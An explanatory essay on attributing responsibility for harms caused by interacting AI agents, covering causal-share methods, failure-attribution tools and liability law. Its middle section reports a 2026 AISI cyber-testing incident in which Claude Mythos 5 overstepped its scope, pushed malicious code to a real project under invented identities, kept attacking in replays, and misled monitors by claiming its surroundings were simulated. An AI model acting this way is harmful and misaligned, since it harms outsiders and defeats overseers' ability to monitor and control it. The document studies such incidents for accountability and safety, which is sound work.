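The method keeps three of the Shapley value's usual properties: the shares add up to the avoidable part of the risk, equal contributors get equal shares, and a party that makes no difference gets nothing. Contrary to what Mu and Najib state, a party's share can fall when the outcome is defined more broadly, even if the broader outcome was avoidable. In the example of the three sellers, C's share is 1/3 if the harm is "sales reached 12 units" but 1/6 if it is "sales reached 10 units", which is broader because it includes every case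 in which sales reached 12. Parties could therefore gain by arguing over how to describe the harm, so a forum should settle the description before anyone calculates shares.

### The "Accountability Horizon"

All these methods assume that some acceptable division exists. The theorem in *The Accountability Horizon* denies this for highly autonomous AI agents. It rests on four conditions, or axioms, for dividing responsibility among individual people and AI agents:

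- **Attributability.** Nobody gets a share without having had some causal effect.
- **Foreseeability.** Nobody's share exceeds the probability they could have given the outcome, knowing what they knew and what they were about to do.
- **Non-vacuity.** At least one party's share is above some minimum.
- **Completeness.** The shares of every type of outcome add up to 1.

The theorem applies to loops in which people and AI agents influence one another. It scores each AI agent's autonomy by multiplying two numbers between 0 and 1: how often the agent acts outside what its supervisor would approve, and how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. Let *Λ* be the lowest score in the loop and *n* the number of parties in the smallest such loop. The paper argues that nobody in the loop can foresee certain outcomes with a probability above 1 − *Λ*. By the foreseeability axiom, no share can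 then exceed 1 − *Λ*, so all the shares together cannot exceed *n*(1 − *Λ*). Completeness requires them to reach 1, which is impossible if

*Λ* > 1 − 1/*n*

For a loop of three, the threshold is about 0.667. In the paper's example of a trading firm, the lowest autonomy score is 0.621, so the shares can total up to 3 × 0.379 = 1.137, enough to divide all the responsibility. If that score rises to 0.700, the shares can total at most 0.900, and a tenth of the responsibility belongs to nobody. The theorem does not apply at any level of autonomy unless there is a loop that includes both people and AI agents.

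The arithmetic is right, but the result depends mostly on the foreseeability axiom, which treats foresight as the probability of the outcome. This makes it impossible to fully assign responsibility for rare harms, even with no AI involved. Someone who knowingly takes a one-in-a-hundred risk with other people's lives could bear at most 1% of the responsibility for a death. The paper says a full division of responsibility always exists below the threshold, but its proof assumes that the parties' foresight adds up to at least 1, and for a rare harm it usually doesn't.

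It is also doubtful that unpredictable agents make outcomes unpredictable. A casino can predict its yearly profit quite well even though nobody can predict each gambler's next bet. The test-kit loop would have run away whatever each agent ordered next, because both stock rules pushed in the same direction. The paper's main bound leaves out how likely the outcome was anyway, though a formula in the appendix allows for it.

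Legal liability often depends instead on whether a party knew, or should have known, that it was taking an unreasonable risk. The proof doesn't hold under this definition of foresight. An operator who knows that its agents are unpredictable knows something important about the risk of using them, so greater autonomy for the agents can increase the operator's accountability.

Assigning duties in advance also avoids the conclusion. *The Accountability Horizon* acknowledges that an organisation can still allocate all the responsibility by naming a human overseer, but this breaks the first two axioms if the overseer had no causal effect. Breaking them matters little for a duty to explain or repair, such as the one Wikipedia's bot operators accept, but it does matter for blame. Blaming an overseer who could neither see nor stop anything would create a moral crumple zone.

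The threshold also rises with the number of parties, reaching 0.9 for a loop of ten, because each extra party can carry a little more of the total. By this measure, adding people to a decision makes accountability easier, which is the opposite of the problem of many hands. The non-vacuity axiom limits this effect only if the minimum share is large enough to matter.

The paper's simulations of 3,000 invented systems confirm only that the model follows its equations. Nobody has yet measured these autonomy scores in a working system. The paper's claim that audits cannot help above the threshold is also narrow, because it counts anything that makes an agent easier to predict as a reduction in autonomy. The theorem therefore does not give companies a reason to stop keeping logs.

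### A causal share is not a share of fault

Every calculation starts from a causal model, and the records alone rarely determine which model is right. Two models can fit everything that investigators observed and still imply different things about what would have happened otherwise. Halpern regards this dependence on a model as an advantage, because it moves the argument to whether the model describes the world well, which lawyers already argue about. An expert who presents a party's share to a forum should therefore also present the model and show how the share changes under the other side's model.

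Feedback loops are hard to model because the standard definitions assume that if one variable affects another, the second does not affect the first. An investigator can usually solve this by treating each round of the test-kit orders as a separate set of variables, but the model then grows quickly. To calculate exact Shapley shares for 20 agents, the investigator must consider more than a million groups and mostly guess what each would have done.

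Even with a perfect model, the result describes how much a party contributed to an outcome, not whether it acted wrongly. Chockler and Halpern say they deliberately left out intentions and the alternatives a person had. In their example, President Truman was partly responsible, in their sense, for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki. To judge whether he acted wrongly, one would also have to ask what else he could have done and what would have followed.

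*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests that evidence of negligent operating policies could shift the balance of blame between agents' operators, and warns that a chain of responsibility through many AI agents may have no unique end. The three-seller model includes neither consideration. If A's owner had tested its program carefully, B's had copied one from the internet, and C's had ignored a warning that its program might cause a crash, all three shares would still be 1/3.

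## Finding the cause of a failure in AI agent systems

The calculations in the previous section start from a model of what would have happened if each party had acted differently. With AI agents, somebody has to work out what would have happened from the log of a failed run. Engineers usually want to know which agent went wrong and at which step, and researchers call the task of finding this out failure attribution.

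Suppose three of the clinic company's agents estimate the cost of equipping a new clinic. At step 6, a research agent copies prices from last year's list. At step 9, a calculating agent adds them up correctly. At step 12, a checking agent is supposed to compare the prices with the current list but approves the estimate without doing so. The estimate is $40,000 too low, and the company finds out when the invoices arrive.

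### One culprit and one step

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang et al., 2025) introduces Who&When, a benchmark for this task. It contains 184 logs of failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. Human annotators labelled each log with the agent at fault and the decisive step, which is the earliest step where correcting the action would have made the run succeed. For the clinic estimate, the label would be the research agent and step 6. Correcting step 12 would also have saved the estimate, but step 6 came first.

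The first results were poor. Du and Chen (2026) report in *Audita* that the best methods named the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%. An engineer who relied on them to find the faulty step would usually look in the wrong place. The figure for agents is also less impressive than it looks, because in a small team a guess would often be right.

Some failures also don't fit a label that names one agent and one step. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) sorts failures into 14 types in three groups. The first group comes from the system's design, as when an agent ignores its role or does not know when to stop. The second comes from poor coordination, as when one agent withholds information that another needs. The third comes from missing or inadequate checks. The clinic estimate involves a failure from the third group as well as a plain mistake, but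 the Who&When label would leave out the checking agent.

### Asking a model to judge the log

The simplest method is to give the log to a language model and ask which agent was at fault. Zhang and colleagues tried three versions. In the first, the model reads the whole log at once. In the second, it reads one step at a time and stops at the first mistake it finds. In the third, it picks the half of the log that it judges to contain the mistake, then halves that part again until one step is left, which takes six questions for a log of 64 steps.

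Judges tend to blame somebody even when nobody is at fault. When Du and Chen gave them simulated robot accidents that had no culprit, the judges named someone in every run, even though the prompt explicitly allowed the answer "NONE". In another set of accidents, a robot struck a worker during maintenance because the party required to order a halt had not done so. Judges blamed an innocent party in 67% to 100% of runs, unless the prompt listed the silent party as a candidate. A judge's prompt should therefore list everyone who had a duty to act, including those who do not appear in the log.

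A log may also contain an agent's justifications, which can mislead a judge. Anthropic tested its monitoring models on an earlier incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. The monitors that read Mythos 5's reasoning would have missed the incident because they accepted the model's argument that its surroundings were simulated.

### Testing one hypothesis at a time

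In May 2026, Qiao, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *VerifyMAS*, proposed starting from the possible errors instead of the agents:

1. Turn each type of error on a fixed list into a hypothesis that names no agent, such as "An agent deviated from the specified task requirements".
2. Have a language model read the whole log and decide whether it supports the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open.
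3. For each supported hypothesis, have the model choose the responsible agent or agents from those in the log.

For the clinic estimate, the log would contradict the explanation "An agent made a mistake in arithmetic". It would support "An agent used outdated information", which implicates the research agent, and "An agent skipped a required check", which implicates the checking agent. The answer can include both agents, unlike Who&When's labels.

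This order also reduces the number of checks. With 14 types of error and nine agents, there are 126 possible pairs. VerifyMAS would run 14 checks on the whole log, then one more for each hypothesis that the log supports. Reading the whole log first helps it find errors that are visible only across several agents' messages. Qiao and colleagues report that it outperformed earlier methods on Who&When and on a second benchmark, with models from several companies.

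The method can find only the types of error on its list, and it identifies the agent and the type of error but not the step where the error occurred. A supported hypothesis shows only that an error happened, and the run might have failed even without that error.

### Replaying the run with one change

Replay tests whether an error made a difference:

1. Restore the run to the moment just before the suspect step.
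2. Change one action, or one piece of information that the agent had, and leave everything else alone.
3. Let the agents continue, with simulated tools if the real ones could do harm.
4. Repeat this many times, along with replays in which nothing has changed, and compare how often the run fails.

The unchanged replays matter because language models do not always respond to the same input in the same way. If 18 of 20 unchanged replays fail, and only 2 of 20 fail when the current price list replaces the old one, the old list clearly contributed to the failure. If only 9 of 20 unchanged replays fail, the original failure was partly due to chance.

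An investigator who reads only the log of an incident might also mistake good luck for a reliable safeguard. In one of its 2026 incidents, Anthropic found that an internal research model had broken into other organisations' systems during a test, and had stopped once it concluded that they were real. When Anthropic reran it from points in the log, the model continued the attack most of the time.

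Using replay to test every step of a 100-step log 20 times takes 2,000 partial runs, so it makes sense to use a judge or a set of hypotheses to choose which steps to test. Du and Chen add that an exact replay requires a fixed copy of the model and an otherwise idle server, because processing several requests together can change the output. A company that rents a model from its developer can usually only compare failure rates.

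Changing one action at a time also fails to identify the causes of overdetermined outcomes. For the three trading programs in the previous section, no single change would have prevented the crash.

### Audita and joint causes

Audita, which Du and Chen described in August 2026, combines replay with a list of each agent's duties. Each agent signs its messages, lists the earlier messages it acted on and states what effect each message should have. The system records all of this in a log that nobody can alter unnoticed.

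After a failure, Audita first discards any message whose intended effect never happened, such as a command to a locked machine. It applies Halpern's modified definition of cause to the remaining messages, assigns each party a degree of responsibility, and replays the run to confirm each cause it reports. For each party, it then lists separately what duties applied, whether the party broke them, whether the breach made a difference, and how much harm resulted. So it can report that a checking agent neglected its duty but that the run would have failed anyway.

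The duties guard against one way of framing an innocent agent. Somebody could program another agent to send a harmful command only if it has just received a message from the innocent one. That message is then a real but-for cause of the harm, and a tamper-proof log cannot prevent this. Audita would report that the innocent agent was involved, but would find it at fault only if it had broken a duty of its own.

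Du and Chen tested Audita on a team of agents solving school mathematics problems. A planner set out the task, three solvers worked on it, an aggregator combined their answers under a stated rule, and a verifier checked the result. The researchers planted errors, with a mix of types based on Cemri and colleagues' taxonomy. They expected few failures with a single planted error to have joint causes. Instead, a solver and the aggregator had jointly caused 138 of 145. (The paper gives the range across its three sets of problems as 95% to 98%, but its own counts work out to 91% to 98%.)

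This finding depends heavily on the design. If the aggregator must take the majority answer and one of three solvers is wrong, the team still gets the problem right, so one planted error can cause a failure only if the aggregator also breaks its rule. Likewise, in any system with an effective checker, an error that gets past the checker is partly the checker's failure.

Some evidence suggests that the pattern occurs elsewhere. In 108 of the 184 Who&When logs (58.7%), an agent whose role was to verify or direct the work stayed silent through the decisive error and was not the agent labelled as responsible for it. But Du and Chen inferred these duties from the agents' role names, so some agents may have had no real chance to notice the error.

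Each method was scored by its responsibility error, the sum of the gaps between the degree of responsibility it assigns each party and that party's true degree. If two parties each have a true degree of 1/2 and a method assigns both 0, its error is 1.

| Method | Responsibility error on the mathematics problems |
|---|---|
| A judge reading the whole log | 0.589 |
| Changing one action at a time | 0.408 |
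| Audita without duties | 0.408 |
| Shapley value | 0.223 |
| Audita with duties and the correct answers | 0.170 |
| Audita with duties only | 0.159 |

### Does the score favour Audita?

The true degrees of responsibility in this test already take duties into account. Without its list of duties, Audita did no better than changing one action at a time. The last two rows of the table show the same thing. When a solver follows every rule and still gets the wrong answer, the version given the correct answer counts this as a breach. Under Du and Chen's standard, an agent that broke no duty is not at fault, so having the correct answer made the score slightly worse.

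A forum may well want that standard, since fault usually depends on duties. But the scores then measure both skill at finding causes and agreement with a particular view of fault. Du and Chen found that changing only the standard reversed the finding on fault in 69.8% of cases, and they recommend stating the standard used in every verdict. A fairer comparison would give every method the same duties and let each name several parties. The Shapley value came fairly close without being given any duties, and was more accurate than Audita when the agents ran on the smallest of the three models tested (0.041 against 0.111).

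Audita also got a perfect score on more than 1,000 simulated robot incidents, whose structures Du and Chen took from 42 public accident records. They determined the correct answers with the same kind of causal analysis that Audita performs, so the score shows that the software applies its definitions correctly, but not that an outside investigator would agree with those definitions.

School mathematics is also an unusually easy setting. Each problem has one right answer, every agent has a fixed role, and the researchers could rerun the whole system exactly. Most companies' agents have vaguer duties, and their work is harder to mark as right or wrong. The clinic company could probably write a usable rule for the agent that checks prices. It would have much more trouble writing one for an agent that decides how much stock to hold, because two sensible people might disagree about what that agent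 should have done. Audita also assumes that agents influence one another only through messages it records, but real agents sometimes do so in other ways.

### The AI Security Institute's July 2026 test

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body, tests what attackers could do with advanced AI models. In July 2026, it ran seven models through a total of 122 attempts at a type of exercise in which an agent must retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report*, published that August, explains that the institute had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the filters that developers use to block dangerous cyber activity. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it was not clear that models trained to respect such limits needed the instruction.

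Claude Mythos 5 caused most of the problems in the UK AISI cybertesting incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the most serious run, it submitted harmful code to a real open-source project and used invented identities to press the maintainer to accept it. A human reviewer recognised the code as malicious and rejected it. On 28 July, three days after the first such actions, AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic, and staff ended all the runs within an hour. AISI found no resulting harm.

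Some of the exercises also had faulty instructions. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) explains that they prohibited the use of a network that the intended solution required. In 7 of 10 runs with this fault, Mythos 5 tried the prohibited route. The fault cannot fully explain the behavior, because AISI also saw agents go out of scope in some runs with correct instructions.

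The runs also influenced one another. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same exercise, with instructions for reusing accounts it had set up. Later agents found and used these accounts. An investigator who treated each run's log as complete would have missed where the later agents got them.

### What the replays showed

In October 2026, AISI and Anthropic each published an analysis of why Mythos 5 had behaved this way. During the incident, the model had repeatedly described the maintainer as simulated, so the obvious explanation was that it had lacked the information to know that the maintainer was real. AISI's analysis, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), tested this explanation by replay.

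In a long run, software periodically replaces the earlier text with a summary so the model has room to continue. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted the harmful code and removed wording that misleadingly described real people as simulated. They added up to 16 clarifications indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test and that the model was on the real internet. They ran 25 replays at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16. In each replay, the model continued from the edited summary for up to 50 turns, with simulated tools.

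Mythos 5 continued the attack, or prepared to, in all 25 replays, even with all 16 clarifications in place. When the researchers questioned it directly with about four clarifications in place, it answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Supplying the information changed the model's answers but not its actions, so a lack of information doesn't explain the attack.

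An explicit prohibition made much more difference. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the 16 clarifications, only 3 of the 25 replays continued the attack. Järviniemi and colleagues stress those three, which are alarming because the model had just been told not to attack. The other 22 matter at least as much for finding the cause, because they suggest that a clear rule about outsiders might have prevented the attack. The experiment does not show whether the prohibition would have worked without the clarifications.

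Anthropic had found a broadly similar result in September, when it replayed the incident with the malicious package. Making it clearer that the internet was real did not meaningfully change what Mythos 5 did, although the model acknowledged possible harm more often. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

Järviniemi and colleagues also looked at how the model justified calling the maintainer simulated. In 90% of its answers, it cited a project file with instructions for an AI coding assistant. This argument is invalid because many human programmers use such assistants. They listed 15 types of invalid argument like this, and every one favoured continuing the attack. They call this "motivated reasoning", since a careless reasoner should make mistakes in both directions. The inference is plausible, but the maintainer was a real person, so bad arguments were always more likely to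 support the false claim that the maintainer was simulated. Stronger evidence is that Mythos 5 used such arguments more often than less capable models from the same company did.

### What contributed to the incident

Several conditions, under the control of two organisations, contributed to the incident. The evidence for each differs in kind and strength.

| Condition | Who controlled it | Would changing it have mattered? |
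|---|---|---|
| Open internet access | AISI | Yes. Without it, the model could not have reached the maintainer. |
| Filters switched off | AISI, as a trusted tester of Anthropic's model | Probably. Anthropic found that the filters on a released model would have blocked three earlier incidents. |
| No rule about outsiders | AISI | Probably. 22 of 25 replays stopped after an explicit prohibition, combined with the clarifications. |
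| Faulty exercises | AISI | Unclear. Agents went out of scope in some correctly configured runs too. |
| No monitoring designed to watch the runs live | AISI | Perhaps. AISI thinks it could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner. |
| The model's own tendencies | Anthropic | Probably. Newer models attacked far less often in simulated tests. |

The last row is based partly on a larger experiment, in which Järviniemi and colleagues placed eight models in 100 simulated scenarios similar to the incident. Mythos 5 tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 32% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 1% for Claude Opus 5 and 0.3% for Mythos 5.1. When Mythos 5 did not go through with an attack, its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, so it might have attacked more often had it been easier.

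These percentages depend on the scenario. In Anthropic's own simulated exercise, which had no permitted solution, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models were safer than Mythos 5 in both experiments, but the problem looked almost solved in only one. Neither experiment shows how often to expect such actions outside a test.

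### What the investigators could not settle

It is unclear why the newer models did better. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better training may have helped, while AISI cannot rule out that the models behaved well because they recognised a test. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that its alignment was being tested in only 2% of the simulated runs, and the newer Claude models did so much more often. A replay cannot easily separate the two explanations, because the model may recognise that the replay is also a test.

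The investigators also could not establish what Mythos 5 "believed" about the maintainer. Their evidence is mostly its written reasoning and its answers to questions, both of which were often inconsistent with its actions. In July, Anthropic had attributed its own earlier incidents to Claude believing that real targets were simulated. In September, it withdrew that explanation and said it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude had said. An inquiry can avoid this problem by reporting what the model did under each condition, which investigators can check.

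The origin of the tendency is also unknown. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded reasoning that let the model finish its task, whether or not the reasoning was sound, but they had no access to the training records. Anthropic, which did have access, found no single root cause when it investigated its own incidents. The biased reasoning did not become more common as training went on, which is some evidence against Järviniemi and colleagues' explanation.

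Both organisations were investigating events they had helped cause, and they shared and discussed their findings as they worked. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two separate inquiries would be. AISI is giving the transcripts to METR for an independent review.

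## Deciding who must answer and who must pay

Once investigators know what contributed to a harm, a forum still has to decide who must explain it and who must pay. This is hardest when nobody involved was at fault. Suppose three of the clinic company's executives have to decide whether the purchasing agent may place orders without a clerk's approval. Company policy allows this only if the agent is accurate, the supplier's quotes are reliable and the spending cap works. Each executive has studied the evidence carefully and doubts a different condition.

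| | Agent accurate? | Quotes reliable? | Cap works? | Allow it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive A | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Executive B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Executive C | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The company counts the votes on each condition and applies its policy to the results. Every condition passes by two votes to one, so the agent may order alone, even though all three executives think it shouldn't. If the agent then buys $90,000 worth of kits that expire, each executive can truthfully say they judged the evidence honestly and thought the permission was a mistake.

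### A company as a responsible party

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit use votes like this one to argue that an organised group can itself be an agent, and can therefore be responsible for what it does. *Group Responsibility* (List 2019) gives the same pattern of votes for three judges deciding whether somebody broke a contract. A group that decides democratically cannot always follow the majority on every question and keep its answers to connected questions consistent. The company's view is therefore not just a summary of what most of its members think.

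List defines an agent as anything that has beliefs and goals and acts on them. Economists explain what firms do by attributing beliefs and goals to them, and if no other explanation works as well, that is a provisional reason to think firms really are agents. To be responsible, an agent must also be able to make moral judgements and act on them, have access to the relevant information, and control its own choices. A company with a working compliance department could meet all three conditions.

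List's main example is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank off Belgium in 1987, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found the operating company "infected with the disease of sloppiness" from top to bottom, but nobody was held legally responsible to a degree that matched the harm. The ferry is a less clear-cut case than the vote, because the crewman who should have closed the bow doors was asleep. But his lapse was a small part of what the inquiry found, and the law at the time made it very difficult to hold anyone responsible for the rest.

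List concedes that wanting somebody to blame does not prove that a company can be blamed. If pedestrians converge on a square and cause a stampede, perhaps nobody is responsible, and the crowd is too disorganised to be an agent. This limits the argument's use for AI agents. The clinic company may be a group agent, but it does not form one with its supplier, because the two have no shared procedure for making decisions. Group responsibility can fill a responsibility gap inside one firm, but when the harm arises between two firms, as it did in the test-kit loop, the forum has two responsible parties and no rule for dividing the loss.

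### Whether the executives were blameless

Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees doubt that votes like the executives' produce what they call a responsibility void, an outcome for which no individual is responsible. In their view, a person is responsible for an outcome if they contributed to it and had a reasonable alternative that was less likely to contribute. According to *The problem of no hands* (Duijf and Van De Putte, 2021), Braham and van Hees argued in 2011 that voters in this position had such an alternative, which was to answer "no" to every question.

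Suppose each of executive A's two colleagues is equally likely to answer yes or no to each question. If A answers honestly, a condition A accepts passes unless both colleagues reject it, and the condition A doubts passes only if both accept it.

Chance of permission if A answers honestly = ¾ × ¾ × ¼ = 9/64, or about 14%

Chance of permission if A answers "no" three times = ¼ × ¼ × ¼ = 1/64, or about 1.6%

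The same is true of B and C, so all three could have done more to prevent the permission, and there is no void.

However, this holds each executive responsible for reporting the evidence honestly. If the company punished honest answers, executives would soon vote strategically, and their votes would no longer show which conditions they doubted. A better criticism is that any of them could have pointed out that they all opposed the result. The company can also prevent the problem by adding a vote on the conclusion and delaying the decision if the two results conflict.

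Duijf and Van De Putte show that some decision rules produce voids even if people may vote dishonestly. Suppose the company allowed the agent to order alone whenever an odd number of conditions passed. An executive's best way to get a refusal was to answer "yes" an even number of times. Each executive answered "yes" twice, but three conditions passed, so the agent could order alone. No executive could have improved their chances of stopping the order. Few companies would adopt such a strange rule. Duijf and Van De Putte prove that voids cannot arise if each answer always counts in the same direction, and a company can easily check for this when writing an approval policy.

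Braham and van Hees prove in *Voids or Fragmentation* that, under general conditions, a procedure without a dictator can rule out voids only if it allows different people to be responsible for different features of the outcome. In their example, a hiring committee chooses between Ben and Alice, who study social choice theory, and Charlie, an econometrician. The vote is tied, and the chair's vote decides it for Ben. The member who voted for Alice is partly responsible for the hiring of a social choice theorist but not for the hiring of a man. The reverse is true of the member who voted for Charlie.

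There may therefore be no one person responsible for everything, even if an inquiry expects to find one. Thompson's advice to describe an outcome narrowly helps here, because a forum can ask separately who allowed orders without approval, who set the stock rule and who left the total off the screen.

### Whether blaming the company lets individuals off

List argues that group responsibility adds to individual responsibility and does not replace it. Members remain responsible if they knowingly and voluntarily carried out the group's action, authorised it, or designed the organisation that produced it. This is a reply to the common objection that holding groups responsible lets individuals escape responsibility. For example, a company may pay a fine at its shareholders' expense while the managers who made the decisions keep their jobs.

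Under this test, the head of operations in the test-kit case cannot use the company's responsibility to avoid personal accountability, because he or she decided to leave the approval screen unchanged after a warning. The clerk carried out the orders unknowingly. The objection is still right about what tends to happen, because once a company has settled, nobody may have a reason to pursue the individuals. A forum that penalises a company should therefore publish its findings about individual roles in the same decision.

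List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, extends the argument to AI systems and treats companies as a kind of artificial intelligence built out of people. An AI system could in principle meet the same three conditions for responsibility, though List accepted that existing systems did not. List proposes that regulators allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the system or its legal representative is fit to be held responsible and has money or insurance to cover compensation. If that is unrealistic, List proposes making owners or operators strictly liable.

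*Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, objects that requiring "moral" AI is too onerous because it is technically difficult and there are other ways to check a system's quality. It also argues that transferring liability to a group fills a gap only if there are independent grounds for holding that group responsible. The second objection matters less for compensation than for blame, because a company can accept in advance a duty to repair damage, as Wikipedia's bot operators do.

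Holding the AI system itself responsible would be riskier. An agent has no money unless somebody gives it some, so a company could put a poorly funded agent between itself and its victims. The requirement for assets or insurance exists partly because List wants to prevent companies from escaping liability on the grounds that "the algorithm did it". But those assets or insurance protect the victim whether or not the agent is morally responsible.

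### The Uber safety driver

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, an Uber employee, was in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over if necessary. She had been looking at her phone, which was streaming a television programme.

In 2019, a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. In 2020, a grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment in 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years' supervised probation.

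The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, published its findings in November 2019. It gave Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and thought an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. But it also found much that Vasquez had not controlled:

- The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her and so failed to predict her path. Uber had not designed it to expect pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.
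- When the software recognised an emergency, it held back braking for one second, a delay that Uber had added to reduce false alarms.
- Uber had switched off the car manufacturer's own automatic braking while its system was driving.
- Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one. It could check recordings of its drivers but rarely did.
- The division had no dedicated safety manager.

The Board attributed Uber's failures to an inadequate safety culture and criticised Arizona's oversight of testing. People who monitor a machine that rarely fails tend to stop paying attention, and the Board found that Uber had not done enough to prevent this.

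Vasquez is only partly a moral crumple zone. Unlike the clerk who approved the test kits, she could have seen the danger by looking up, and watching for it was her job. But hers was the only criminal conviction, even though people at Uber had decided how much would depend on one person's attention. The questions that a forum has to answer were also handled separately. Vasquez was punished, Uber paid a settlement to members of Herzberg's family, and the fullest explanation came from a board that has no power to penalise anyone.

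### Rules for deciding who pays

A legal system can choose among several rules for cases like these, or combine them.

| Rule | What the victim must prove | Who pays | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | The defendant was careless, and this caused the harm | The careless party | Victims get nothing if everyone was careful or they cannot prove otherwise |
| Strict liability | The defendant's product or activity caused the harm | Whoever the law names | It can make a useful activity too expensive |
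| Joint and several liability | Several defendants are liable for the same harm | Any of them, for the full amount | A minor contributor may pay for a bankrupt one |
| A named senior manager | Usually nothing, because a regulator enforces the rule | Nobody, unless there is also a fine | It does not compensate anyone |
| Compulsory insurance | Whatever the underlying liability rule requires | The insurer, up to a limit | Firms have less reason to be careful if premiums ignore their conduct |

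Joint and several liability matters most when one party has no money. Suppose a court divides a loss of $100,000 into $70,000 for a start-up and $30,000 for a bank, and the start-up is bankrupt. If each owes only its own share, the victim gets $30,000. Under joint and several liability, the bank pays the full $100,000 and is left with a worthless claim against the start-up. Kornhauser and Revesz (2000), in *Joint Tortfeasors*, conclude that neither arrangement always deters harm better, because the effect depends on how solvent the defendants are.

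Naming a manager settles who must explain, but it works only if the manager has some power over the risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines a comparable rule in the EU's code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI models. A developer must assign responsibility for overseeing serious risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance. It must also give those people enough staff, money, information and computing power. Without the second requirement, a company could appoint someone like the nine-day director and claim to have complied.

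Compulsory insurance ensures there is money to compensate the victim, up to the policy limit. Insurers that charge lower premiums to firms with good logs and enforced limits on their systems also give firms a reason to adopt these measures. For AI agents, however, insurers have little past data for estimating how much the measures reduce risk.

### Why splitting the loss can make everyone careless

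Dividing a loss fairly may leave nobody with enough reason to prevent the next one. Suppose two firms' agents trade with each other and sometimes harm outsiders. Each firm can take one precaution, which costs 6 and prevents harm of 10. If neither firm does, the total harm is 30. If both do, the remaining harm is 10, which is unavoidable.

Both precautions are worth taking, since each prevents more harm than it costs. But if a court always divides the harm equally, neither firm takes its precaution, because it would spend 6 to save only 5 and the other firm would get the rest of the benefit.

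Changing the shares does not solve this. For both firms to be careful, each would have to lose at least 6 by skipping its precaution. If one firm skips, the harm rises by 10, but a court that sees only the total harm can't tell which one did. The court would have to charge each firm 6 more, or 12 in all, for 10 of extra harm.

*Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom, 1982) analysed this free-rider problem for people who produce something together. The problem arises because the members' shares must add up exactly to the total, a condition Border calls budget balance in *Moral hazard in teams*. Holmstrom concluded that somebody outside the team has to run an incentive scheme that breaks this condition.

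For the two firms, that could mean making each liable for the whole harm. Each firm then saves 10 by taking its precaution, so both do. A negligence rule also works. If a careless firm must pay for the harm its precaution would have prevented, skipping the precaution costs 10 and taking it costs 6.

| | Equal split | Full liability for each | Negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a firm saves by taking its precaution | 5 | 10 | 10 |
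| Spending on precautions | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Harm that still occurs | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| What the firms pay for harm | 30 | 20 | 0 |
| Harm left with victims | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Precautions and harm together cost 30 under the equal split and 22 under the other two rules, but those two rules have drawbacks. Under full liability, the firms pay 20 for harm of 10. Giving the extra 10 to victims would reward false claims, so it should probably go to a public fund. Full liability may also drive the firms out of a useful trade. Suppose the trade earns each firm 14, so that it is worth 28 and costs society 22. Each firm would spend 6 on its precaution and pay 10 for the remaining harm, so both would lose 2 and leave the trade.

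Under a negligence rule, victims bear the harm that occurs even when firms take reasonable precautions. The rule also requires a court to know which precautions were reasonable and whether each firm took them. When the harm arises from interactions between AI agents, a court can know this only if the firms kept records, so poor logs make the legal system more likely to adopt rules that don't depend on them.

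Joint and several liability does not solve the incentive problem by itself. The victim can collect everything from one firm, but if that firm then recovers half from the other, each again bears half the loss. The problem is solved if the court deciding the claim between the firms charges the loss to the one that skipped its precaution.

### The law in the European Union

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, will make compensation easier to get for some harms. It makes manufacturers strictly liable for damage from defective products, including software, and covers products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. A company also counts as a manufacturer if it sells somebody else's agent under its own name, or if it substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and then supplies it or puts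 it into service.

Several provisions suit harms with many contributors. In deciding whether a product is defective, a court must consider the product's ability to keep learning and the foreseeable effects of other products connected to it. A manufacturer cannot escape liability by showing that a defect appeared after the sale if the defect came from software the manufacturer still controls. This covers much of what worried Matthias about the lift that changed its own settings. However, a manufacturer can still defend itself by proving that the state of scientific knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect.

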